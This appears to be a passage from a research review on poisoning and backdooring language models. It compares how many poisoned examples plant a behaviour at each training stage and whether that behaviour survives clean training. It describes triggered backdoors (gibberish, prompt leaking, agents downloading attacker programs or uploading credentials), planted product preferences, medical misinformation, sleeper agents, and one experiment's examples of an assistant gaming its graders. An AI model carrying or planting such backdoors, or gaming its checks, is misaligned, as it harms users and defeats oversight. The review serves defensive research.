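Much smaller shares of bad data had a visible effect when the clean data was more general. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical answers into ordinary instruction data and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad data, or about 100 examples alongside 10,000 from Alpaca, the honesty score fell by 25% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 8% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Alpaca's general instructions probably contain little that contradicts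 bad medical advice. Dishonesty under pressure is also a milder failing than the malice OpenAI tested for, and may take less poison to produce.

A second test of deception gave less consistent results. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after training on clean data alone, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Hu, Wang and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30% bad data to become clearly more deceptive, but the drop at 50% makes that threshold doubtful. Qwen's rate rose more steadily, from 18.9% with clean data to 26.3% with 20% bad data.

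*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty when 1% to 5% of the data was bad. Reducing the share from 50% brought only marginal improvements, so the harm was far from proportional to the share of bad data.

### When dilution creates a trigger

A model fine-tuned on diluted poisoned data may pass the usual tests and still be misaligned in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the chat data kept the misalignment rate on standard questions below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1.

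The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code. With 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. With 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Even models trained on 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment.

In effect, the clean data had given the behaviour a trigger. All the bad examples involved code and none of the clean ones did, so the model could fit both by behaving badly only when a prompt looked like code. That would also explain why GPT-4o's rate barely changed when the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, since clean chat does not contradict anything the model learned about code.

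This happened even when the good and bad data looked much more alike. Dubiński and colleagues built sets of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, the rate of misaligned answers reached 8.7% on one question.

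The clean data would have to cover the same situations as the poison to dilute the behaviour everywhere. OpenAI's mixes of good and bad health advice came closer to this, because the good and bad answers did not obviously differ in subject or format. Mixing in ordinary chat is easier, but it may only suppress the behaviour in tests that resemble ordinary chat and leave it in place elsewhere.

Combining the parameters of two fine-tuned models can also dilute a behaviour. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), merging a misaligned model's LoRA parameters with those of a harmless one removed broad misalignment before it removed the narrow harm the model had learned in training. A developer who tested only for broad misalignment could therefore miss a model that still gave bad medical advice.

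The choice of bad examples also matters, so two attacks with the same number and share of them could have very different results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that a fixed amount of bad data did more harm in the model tested when it was spread over many topics than when it was concentrated in a few. Wan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they spread their poisoned examples over 36 tasks. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ from model to model.

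### Opinions planted in pretraining

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts comments on many websites to promote one company over a rival. The pairs were Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna, following an earlier study of belief manipulation by Zhang and colleagues. For each pair, they repeated 40 short texts throughout the training data until the texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

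They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. To test a model, they took 20 new statements favouring the attacker's company, swapped the two names in each, and counted how often the model gave the original a higher probability than the swapped version. Models trained on clean data did so 52% to 55% of the time, so the attack had almost no existing preference to overcome.

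In the smallest model, the three poison levels raised this figure by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. In the largest, they raised it by 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points. The larger model saw twenty times as many poisoned tokens at the same share, which makes it possible to compare runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens but very different shares:

| Parameters | Poisoned tokens | Share of training tokens | Increase in preference |
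|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 600,000 | 0.01% | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 2.8 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

The first two runs had about the same effect despite a tenfold difference in the share of poisoned tokens. The middle two differ by about five points, and the run with more clean data had the weaker effect. The last two are close, but the effect levels off at around 20 points, so their similarity is weaker evidence. The number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than their share does, even without a trigger.

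This seems to conflict with the idea that clean data dilutes such attacks. One explanation is that ordinary web text rarely contains opinions on whether Citroen is better than Renault, so little of it contradicted the poison. Another is that the larger models were more vulnerable, which hid the dilution, as may have happened in the gibberish runs. Each model size was trained on only one amount of data, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

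The smallest amount of poison was about 26,000 tokens, or some 500 comments of around 50 tokens each. Graf and colleagues estimate that only 0.13% of crawled web pages would both accept a comment and keep it through text extraction and filtering, so an attacker would have to try about 400,000 pages to get 500 comments into the training data.

Instruction tuning on clean chat and safety data then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest poison level, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%. The 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 of 20.7 points and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0, both under 15%.

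After instruction tuning, the amount of poison also stopped mattering. The increases in the largest model were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points for the three levels, although the highest level had a hundred times as much poison as the lowest. Differences this small may be noise, because the study used only 20 test statements per pair of companies. A few hundred comments may be enough to shift a small base model slightly, but the study gives no reliable estimate of how many it would take to change the opinions a finished assistant expresses.

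The test also measures only which of two given statements is more probable. A model could assign a higher probability to the attacker's statement and still rarely write anything like it, as in the DPO experiments on negative views of AI.

### Medical misinformation at two stages

Among attacks without a trigger, medical misinformation comes closest to a shared goal. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the pretraining tokens with false medical claims, using The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, this raised harmful completions by 4.8% and left scores on standard benchmarks unchanged.

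In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on summaries of 1,000 hospital patients' notes. The task was to say whether each patient should get a Covid-19 vaccine, and the poisoned answers advised against it and gave a plausible medical reason. In tests on 200 other patients, training on poisoned answers cut GPT-4o's rate of recommending the vaccine from 88% to 20%, and GPT-4's from 100% to 2.5%.

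Yang and colleagues then varied the share of poisoned examples. In the vaccine attack, the effect kept growing as the share rose. In a related attack that made models order unnecessary CT scans and X-rays, the effect also grew, but levelled off when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. The clean examples in both datasets answered the same question about similar patients, so they contradicted the poisoned ones as directly as clean data can.

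| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | false medical claims | advice against a Covid-19 vaccine |
| Poisoned share | 0.001% of tokens | up to 100% of examples |
| Number of poisoned texts | about 2,000 per 100 billion tokens, at 500 tokens each | up to 1,000 |
| Clean data | text on all subjects | mostly sound answers to the same question |
| Effect | 4.8% more harmful completions | vaccine recommendations down by 68 points in GPT-4o |

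Pretraining looks much easier to poison when the attacks are compared by the share of training data they poisoned. But the two attacks used similar numbers of poisoned examples, and the one on fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Neither comparison can establish which stage takes less poisoned data to attack, because the studies used different models and one counted harmful completions while the other counted recommendations. No experiment has planted the same medical claim in one model's pretraining and fine-tuning data and tested both in the same way.

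The shares are especially misleading because they refer to different kinds of clean data. Most of The Pile has nothing to do with any particular medical claim, so 0.001% of its tokens could be a large fraction of the text on a narrow subject. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical terms in The Pile, and that the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. If clean text weakens these attacks by contradicting the false claims, a false claim about an obscure medicine should need far fewer poisoned pages than one about blood pressure, even in the same data set.

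## Experiments that follow the poison through later training

Most of the budgets so far were measured immediately after the poisoned stage. But when a developer trains a model in several stages, users only get the final version. An attacker who poisons an early stage therefore needs enough examples for the behaviour to survive later training on clean data. Researchers call this persistence.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs to reach a given success rate thus depends on whether success is measured right after the poisoned stage or in the released model. The two numbers can be far apart. Sanderson and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor with 90 poisoned refusals, but clean PPO then brought its success rate close to zero.

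### Four goals carried from pretraining to a chatbot

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on partly poisoned data. Each model saw 100 billion tokens, so the fixed poisoned share of 0.1% came to 100 million tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean instruction tuning and clean DPO, both on a mix of helpful conversations and safety data. Souly and colleagues later set out to improve on the study's use of a fixed share.

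They tried four goals, each in separate models:

- **Gibberish.** After DPO, the poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as those of clean models.
- **Prompt extraction.** The trigger makes the model repeat the text it was given, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten extraction attack.
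- **Biased comparisons.** This attack has no trigger. It makes the model favour one product over a rival, or get a factual comparison wrong. The finished chatbots gave the attacker's answer the higher probability more often than clean models did.
- **Jailbreak.** The finished chatbots showed no consistent rise in unsafe answers when the trigger followed a harmful request.

Three of the four attacks lasted, although Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from a clean model as persistence. They tested the models in conversation, which a model fresh from pretraining handles poorly, so they gave only sample outputs for that stage. They therefore measured how much of each behaviour remained after the clean training, but not how much that training had removed.

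The jailbreak may have failed because safety training overwrote it, or because the models had trained on too little data, only about 5% of the usual amount, to ever be capable of a coherent harmful answer. The trigger still affected the poisoned models, which often produced rambling nonsense when it was present.

Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison for gibberish, the most successful attack. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The backdoor clearly lasted at 0.001% (1 million tokens), but not clearly at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In Souly and colleagues' experiments, which stopped at pretraining, 250 documents (420,000 tokens) planted a gibberish backdoor and 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) did not. The two ranges overlap, so making a gibberish backdoor last may take hardly more poisoned tokens than planting it.

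The comparison looks less favourable to the attacker when the poison is counted in documents rather than tokens. Zhang and colleagues used much shorter texts, so their million tokens probably amounted to several thousand documents. The two studies also used different models and different tests for gibberish.

### Training aimed at the planted behaviour

Souly and colleagues tested how much training it takes to remove their German backdoor when the training targets that behaviour directly. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and built 2,000 counter-examples that paired German questions with English answers, as a developer's safety training would pair harmful requests with refusals.

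They started with two GPT-3.5-turbo models that they had backdoored, one with 90 poisoned examples and the other with 180, each in a set of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 counter-examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 the attack success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. So the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker had used. In Pythia, where the backdoor came from pretraining, the 2,000 counter-examples brought the rate close to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model on the Alpaca instructions.

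The researchers knew which behaviour to train against, but a real developer seldom would. The researchers' counter-examples also taught the models not to answer in German even when the user wrote in German, which would make this a poor fix for a product with German users.

The counter-examples worked even though they targeted German questions in general, not the trigger. Earlier experiments seemed to show that clean examples without the trigger hardly weaken a backdoor and may even help keep it hidden. Timing probably explains the difference. When clean and poisoned examples are mixed, the model must keep distinguishing triggered prompts from ordinary ones to fit both. Once the poisoned examples stop, fitting the data no longer requires that distinction, and general training towards English answers or refusals can carry over to prompts with the trigger.

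This may also explain why the gibberish attack outlasted the jailbreak attack in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. A pretrained model tends to comply with harmful requests, so safety training has a lot to correct, and the correction can also affect requests that contain the trigger. The model already answers prompts fluently when the trigger is absent, so training on chat data has little to correct that would affect the gibberish behavior.

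Clean training unrelated to the backdoor removes it more slowly. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in Pythia with five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then ran the rest of the original schedule on clean text. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The model soon stopped switching to German for strings that merely resembled the trigger. Some clean training can therefore help an attacker by making the backdoor harder to set off by accident.

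How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how the poisoned examples were distributed across batches. Souly and colleagues compared backdoors planted with three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. All three attacks initially succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but they faded at different speeds under clean pretraining. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three runs, the researchers did not try to derive a rule.

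### Backdoors fine-tuned into finished models

Much of the worry about backdoors persisting through later training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to Souly and colleagues, that study fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to show two backdoor behaviours, one of which was writing code with security flaws. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Further supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models.

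Zhang and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors in a separate fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. The study therefore showed that a firmly planted backdoor can last, but it provides little evidence about the smallest number of examples needed to plant one that lasts. The contrast with the failed pretraining jailbreak may also come from the attacks' different goals, since ordinary safety data contains many refusals but probably little that would correct insecure code.

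Ordinary fine-tuned backdoors look less alarming in more recent experiments. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger made a software agent upload a file of credentials. The training data had 2,345 poisoned examples, each with a clean counterpart, and the attack worked on all 100 test prompts right after fine-tuning.

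The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates on records of agents successfully fixing software, followed by reinforcement learning on similar tasks:

| Model | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

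In *SilentCall*, planting a similar attack took about 1,000 poisoned examples. Zhan and colleagues used more than twice as many, but their attack succeeded at most 20% of the time after clean fine-tuning. They did not vary the number of examples, so it is unknown how many an attack would need to keep a success rate of, say, 90%. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested smaller models and reports that clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of simple backdoors to 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in a Llama model with 1 billion.

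Reinforcement learning left the remaining backdoor about where it was. One percentage point is a single test prompt, so a change that small isn't meaningful. In another test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but Zhan and colleagues do not know whether that would happen again. A likely reason the backdoor generally changed so little is that reinforcement learning corrects only what the agent does during training. If the trigger never comes up, the agent never issues the malicious command, so it loses no reward for it.

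### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues planted an agent backdoor while pretraining models with the Qwen3 design, then put them through clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, the longest sequence of later training in these experiments. Instruction tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work. DPO used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks.

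The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. An attacker would have to place the rare-string trigger where the agent will read it, but the ordinary-string trigger, a type of file path, can appear in a user's own request.

The main success rates for this attack count how many of roughly 1,000 test prompts led to at least one hit in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the relevant figure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. They also report the success rate of a single attempt, which is much lower. These are the averages over three seeds for the model with 4 billion parameters at 0.1% poison:

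| Tested after | Ordinary string, at least one hit in 32 | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, at least one hit in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Instruction tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The finished agent issued the attacker's command about half the time with the ordinary string and about once in 55 attempts with the rare string.

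The gap between the two measures also shows how the successes are distributed. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one hit in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For p = 1.8%, this gives about 44%, but the measured figure is 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on a small group of prompts. The rare string worked at least once on about a tenth of the prompts, and on those it worked in about one attempt in six.

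Clean instruction tuning made the backdoor much more visible. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the test's chat format, which the model learns only during instruction tuning. After pretraining, the attack reached 85.0% in one of the three runs with the ordinary string and only 1.3% in another, yet all three ended above 87%. Testing right after pretraining would have greatly overestimated how many poisoned examples this attack needs, so an early test can mislead a developer in either direction.

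DPO and reinforcement learning then changed little. The DPO data was about harmful requests, which are unrelated to file paths or downloads. The model went through about 718,000 clean examples in instruction tuning, counting repeats, whereas 100,000 were enough to remove the jailbreak backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama by fine-tuning. But Hu and colleagues used about half a million poisoned documents, thousands of times the 20 to 100 or so that were enough to plant the backdoor in Llama.

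Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the requests in the prompts rather than the triggers. Prompts with the ordinary string asked the agent to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. Prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The malicious command therefore fits the first kind of request much better. Clean models never issued it on either set of prompts, so the poison was necessary in both cases.

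The content of the poisoned documents mattered even more. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of document that linked the trigger to the command in different ways. At the same 0.1% share, one kind gave the 92.7% and 10.5% reported above, and the other gave 3.2% and 0.0%. An estimate of how much poison an attack needs to survive later training therefore applies only to the design tested, and a developer who tests a weak design could conclude that 0.1% is harmless.

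The finished agents showed little other sign of the backdoor. Without the trigger, they issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on general benchmarks and command-line tasks.

### How few documents leave a lasting backdoor

Hu and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with fewer poisoned documents, using the rare string, to see how far they could reduce the poison. They ran each smaller amount with only one seed. That seed had given 20.0% at the full 0.1%, so 20.0% is a fairer baseline than the three-seed average of 10.5%.

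| Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | At least one hit in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With a tenth as many poisoned documents, the attack succeeded only a twenty-fifth as often. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise, since it is the difference between about 8 prompts and 14. Even so, the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor did survive from 2,500 documents. A one-in-1,400 chance per attempt could still be useful to an attacker who can reach many agents. To succeed on a tenth of prompts in this run, an attacker would have needed between 50,000 and 500,000 documents.

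The 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the 420,000 that planted gibberish in all of the models Souly and colleagues pretrained, but half the amount at which gibberish clearly survived instruction tuning and DPO. A specific command is much harder to leave in a finished model than gibberish. The agent backdoor needed at least 10 million tokens, and perhaps close to 100 million, to still work on a tenth of prompts after later training.

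It is largely unknown how many poisoned documents the ordinary string, the more dangerous trigger, needs to survive later training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues tested it only with about 500,000 documents, which gave a 92.7% success rate, and with 250, which gave 0%. In the two smaller models, 2,500 documents gave 0% by the end of training. The ordinary string did much better than the rare string at the full amount, so it might still work at 50,000 documents, where the rare string had almost stopped working.

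### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

In these experiments, larger models ended up with stronger backdoors. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over a rival. After instruction tuning, the preference kept about 40% of its effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest.

The findings conflict partly because the studies took measurements at different stages. Graf and colleagues measured the preference before and after instruction tuning, so their figures show how much of it was lost. Hu and colleagues had no usable measurement before instruction tuning. Between the end of instruction tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, their two smaller models kept about 92% and 93% of their success rate with the ordinary string, and the largest kept all of it. Nearly all of the difference between sizes was therefore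 present when instruction tuning ended. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain a rare association better through later training, but the larger models may instead have learned it better in pretraining.

This doesn't remove the conflict, because the finished models also differ in opposite directions. The attack's goal is a possible explanation, but the lack of a trigger can't be the whole of it. Clean examples on the same subject can dilute a preference that has no trigger, but general chat and safety data probably contains few comparisons of Citroen with Renault. Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences without a trigger, including the three pairs of companies that Graf and colleagues later reused. Those preferences survived both instruction tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size.

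The poison also differed in variety. Hu and colleagues spread theirs over thousands of topics and many writing styles, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts. At about 50 tokens per text, their largest model was trained on each one roughly 26,000 times at the highest level of poison. Zhang and colleagues also used 40 texts per comparison, but divided the poison among 100 comparisons, so each text appeared far less often. Heavy repetition may lead a larger model to memorise particular wordings, which chat training could override more easily than a general preference. However, before instruction tuning the models also favoured the chosen company in new statements, so they had learned more than the wordings.

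Later training may matter most. Nearly half of Hu and colleagues' instruction data trained the model to write commands, the skill the backdoor depends on. Larger models presumably learned that skill better and so carried out the attack better. The chat and safety data in Graf and colleagues' study gave the models no comparable practice at recommending companies. Graf and colleagues also tested the finished models in a chat format different from the poison's, and the larger models may have tied the preference more closely to the original format.

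Both differences seem to be more convincing explanations than the absence of a trigger, but no one has varied them separately. A direct test would plant both goals in the same models, using equally diverse poison, and give all the models the same later training.

Other studies are inconclusive about the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but they saw no clear effect of size for the other attack goals. The models in which Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor show no steady trend either. The result for the 30-billion-parameter model is hard to interpret because planting the backdoor cut its share of solved software tasks from 33.7% to 6.7% before any clean training began.

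Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest agent. But they trained all three of their models on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. They also left out midtraining, and they note that its effect on poison is unknown.

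## Fitted formulas and theory of why number matters more than share

Within one training stage, the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs hardly changes as the clean data grows, but it ranges from about ten to hundreds of thousands across stages and attack goals. No theory yet explains both facts, though a few formulas and simple models explain parts of them.

### Three formulas for the attack success rate

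Souly and colleagues looked for formulas that predict the ASR from the size of the training set, n, and the number of poisoned examples in it, b. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of simple operations and keeps the simplest one that fits the data. It found these:

- German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo: ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b)
- Jailbreak backdoor in Llama: ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)
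- German backdoor in Pythia's pretraining: ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^b)

In the GPT-3.5-turbo formula, a model trained without poison has an ASR of 2/n, or 0.2% for 1,000 examples. The logarithm of this rate is negative, and each poisoned example brings it 10% closer to zero, which corresponds to an ASR of 100%. The size of the training set affects only the starting point. Setting the ASR to 80% and taking logarithms twice gives the poison budget:

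0.9^b × ln(n/2) = ln(1/0.8) = 0.223

b = ln( ln(n/2) / 0.223 ) / ln(1/0.9)

- For 1,000 examples, b is about 32.
- For 10,000, it is about 35.
- For 100,000, it is about 37.
- For a billion, far beyond the data, it would be about 43.

The measured budget was 50 to 90, well above these figures. Rounding may explain the gap, because the published base of 0.9 has only one digit. A base of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, would give budgets of about 54 and 63 for the smallest and largest sets. Whatever the base, a hundredfold increase in data raises the budget by about 17%, so the formula describes the weak effect of n better than it describes the budget itself.

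Even the 17% is uncertain. The researchers told the program to choose a formula containing n, so n's presence is not evidence that it matters. They also warn that slightly different data, or a different set of allowed operations, could produce another formula. The Llama formula is clearly flawed because it can never exceed 86%, and one Llama model reached 96%.

The Pythia formula doesn't contain n, and it gives an ASR of 80% at b = 3.2. The paper defines b as the number of poisoned samples, but b can't be a count of single sequences here. It seems to count batches of 1,024 sequences, because the formula gives 90% at b = 4, which matches the experiment in which Pythia reached a high ASR after four fully poisoned batches. On that reading, 3.2 batches would be about 3,300 sequences. Comparing 3.2 directly with the 32 for fine-tuning would wrongly suggest that the pretraining attack needed a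 tenth as many examples.

In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, the batch size was one, so b was also the number of training steps that contained poison. If b counts batches in Pythia, both formulas describe the effect of a poisoned step, which brings the logarithm of the ASR 10% closer to zero in GPT-3.5-turbo and 63% closer in Pythia. Each poisoned step in Pythia contained a thousand times as many poisoned examples.

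### Why clean data barely opposes a trigger

A toy model shows why the amount of clean data might matter so little. Suppose the probability of a German answer is σ(w₀ + w × t), where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The parameter w₀ sets the general tendency to answer in German, and w sets the trigger's effect. After one example, training changes w by

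η × (y − σ(w₀ + w × t)) × t

where η is the learning rate and y is 1 if the example's answer is German and 0 if it is English. For a clean example, t is 0, so w does not change, however many clean examples there are. Every poisoned example pushes w up. Clean examples do make w₀ more negative, which w must overcome, but they have less and less effect as the model becomes confident in English. The budget would therefore rise with the amount of clean data, but only slowly.

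When the poison has no trigger, clean examples dilute it because clean and poisoned examples both act on w₀, in opposite directions. The LessWrong discussion *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* calls this "pushing back".

In a real language model, the parameters that handle the trigger also serve other purposes, so clean training can disturb a backdoor, as it did when Pythia's German backdoor slowly faded. Souly and colleagues propose only that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison. The rest of this account is a plausible interpretation that no one has tested directly in a language model.

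Work on image models supports the idea that number matters more than share. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million, four years before the similar result for language models. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tracked gradients, which determine the direction and size of updates, in image classifiers under eight backdoor attacks. Poisoned images produced consistent gradients, while clean images produced diverse ones. Consistent updates add up, so a small number of poisoned examples can have a large combined effect.

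Statistical theory also suggests that an unusual trigger helps an attack. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's error on clean and triggered inputs. The further the trigger moves an input from the clean data, the less the two kinds of input interfere with each other.

Theory has been less successful at explaining why attacks work with a small, fixed number of poisoned examples. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), some earlier limits on an attack's success are tight only when poison makes up a large share of the data. With a small, fixed number of poisoned examples, they loosen in proportion to the size of the training set. The paper proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to attack linear models and simple neural networks,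 but these are much easier to analyse than a language model.

### Steps, batches and starting models

If this account is right, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how many training steps contain poison, how much each of those steps changes the model, and how much the model has to change for the attack to work. All three differ between training stages.

The evidence is best for the learning rate, since raising it reduced the number of poisoned examples that fine-tuning attacks needed in both GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama. The reduction was less than proportional in GPT-3.5-turbo, where a 16-fold increase in the learning rate cut the number needed only 4.5-fold.

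The effect of batch size is harder to assess. Scattering 250 poisoned documents through pretraining planted the gibberish backdoor, but under plain gradient descent they should have had almost no effect, because a poisoned example's influence is inversely proportional to batch size.

The optimizer may explain why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If only poison affects a parameter, a small gradient gets scaled up, and the parameter moves about as far whether poison makes up 10% or 50% of the batch. This fits the Pythia experiments, where putting more poison in each batch saved only a few training steps. It is still a hypothesis, because Souly and colleagues did not compare optimizers. Clarke and colleagues did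 compare them, using a backdoor that makes a model answer in German, which they planted through lists of numbers. Gemma, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered 88% to 98% of triggered prompts in German when trained with AdamW, and none when trained with plain gradient descent at any of three learning rates. They caution that the runs with plain gradient descent may have been too short.

The starting model's influence is the least certain part, because training on clean data before introducing the poison raised the number of poisoned examples needed in Llama but had no visible effect in Pythia.

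### Poison that needs clean data

Clarke and colleagues' results are the hardest to reconcile with a simple count of poisoned examples. They use the term homeopathic learning for cases where poison does little by itself but plants a backdoor once the developer adds similar clean data. Besides the German backdoor, they found it in three quite different settings:

- **Misalignment.** The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade its work, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Qwen3-8B trained on 970 of them gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt it was 4.5%.
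- **Old bird names.** The researchers trained models on 600 requests from a user called Michael, answered with bird names that are no longer in use. On general questions from Michael, at most 10% of answers took on a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, raised this to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3% in Gemma. These rates are probably too high, because a hand check confirmed the persona in only 55.5% of a sample that the automatic judge had counted.
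- **Handwritten digits.** A small classifier learned from 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the label 7. The patch made it read 9.8% of other digits as 7. With 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 added, the figure was 60.5%. Adding clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

In the misalignment experiment, about 194 poisoned examples had a larger effect than 970, so neither a larger number nor a larger share made the attack stronger. The type of clean data also mattered. When general instructions from Alpaca replaced the similar tasks, the misalignment rate was 9.7%. With mathematics problems, it was 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone.

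### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues put their explanation, that clean examples provide contrast, into mathematical form with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. In the German experiment, the model has to divide the credit for the trait between the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Let u be the part it assigns to the task and v the part it assigns to the trigger, with the full trait equal to 1. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

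n_p × (1 − u − v)² + (a + q × n_c) × u² + c × v²

The poisoned examples push *u* + *v* towards 1. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they push *u* towards 0. *q*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The penalty has the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the trigger, none showing the trait. The task is a much stronger signal than the trigger name, so the model can fit the data through the task with a smaller coefficient, which makes *a* much smaller than *c*.

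At the minimum, n_p × (1 − u − v), (a + q × n_c) × u and c × v are all equal, which gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

An ordinary chat prompt can contain the name but not the number task, so only v affects the answer. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which the researchers chose for illustration, and closely matching clean data (q = 1):

- 5,000 poisoned examples alone give v = 3%.
- 100,000 poisoned examples alone also give 3%.
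- 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples give 76%.

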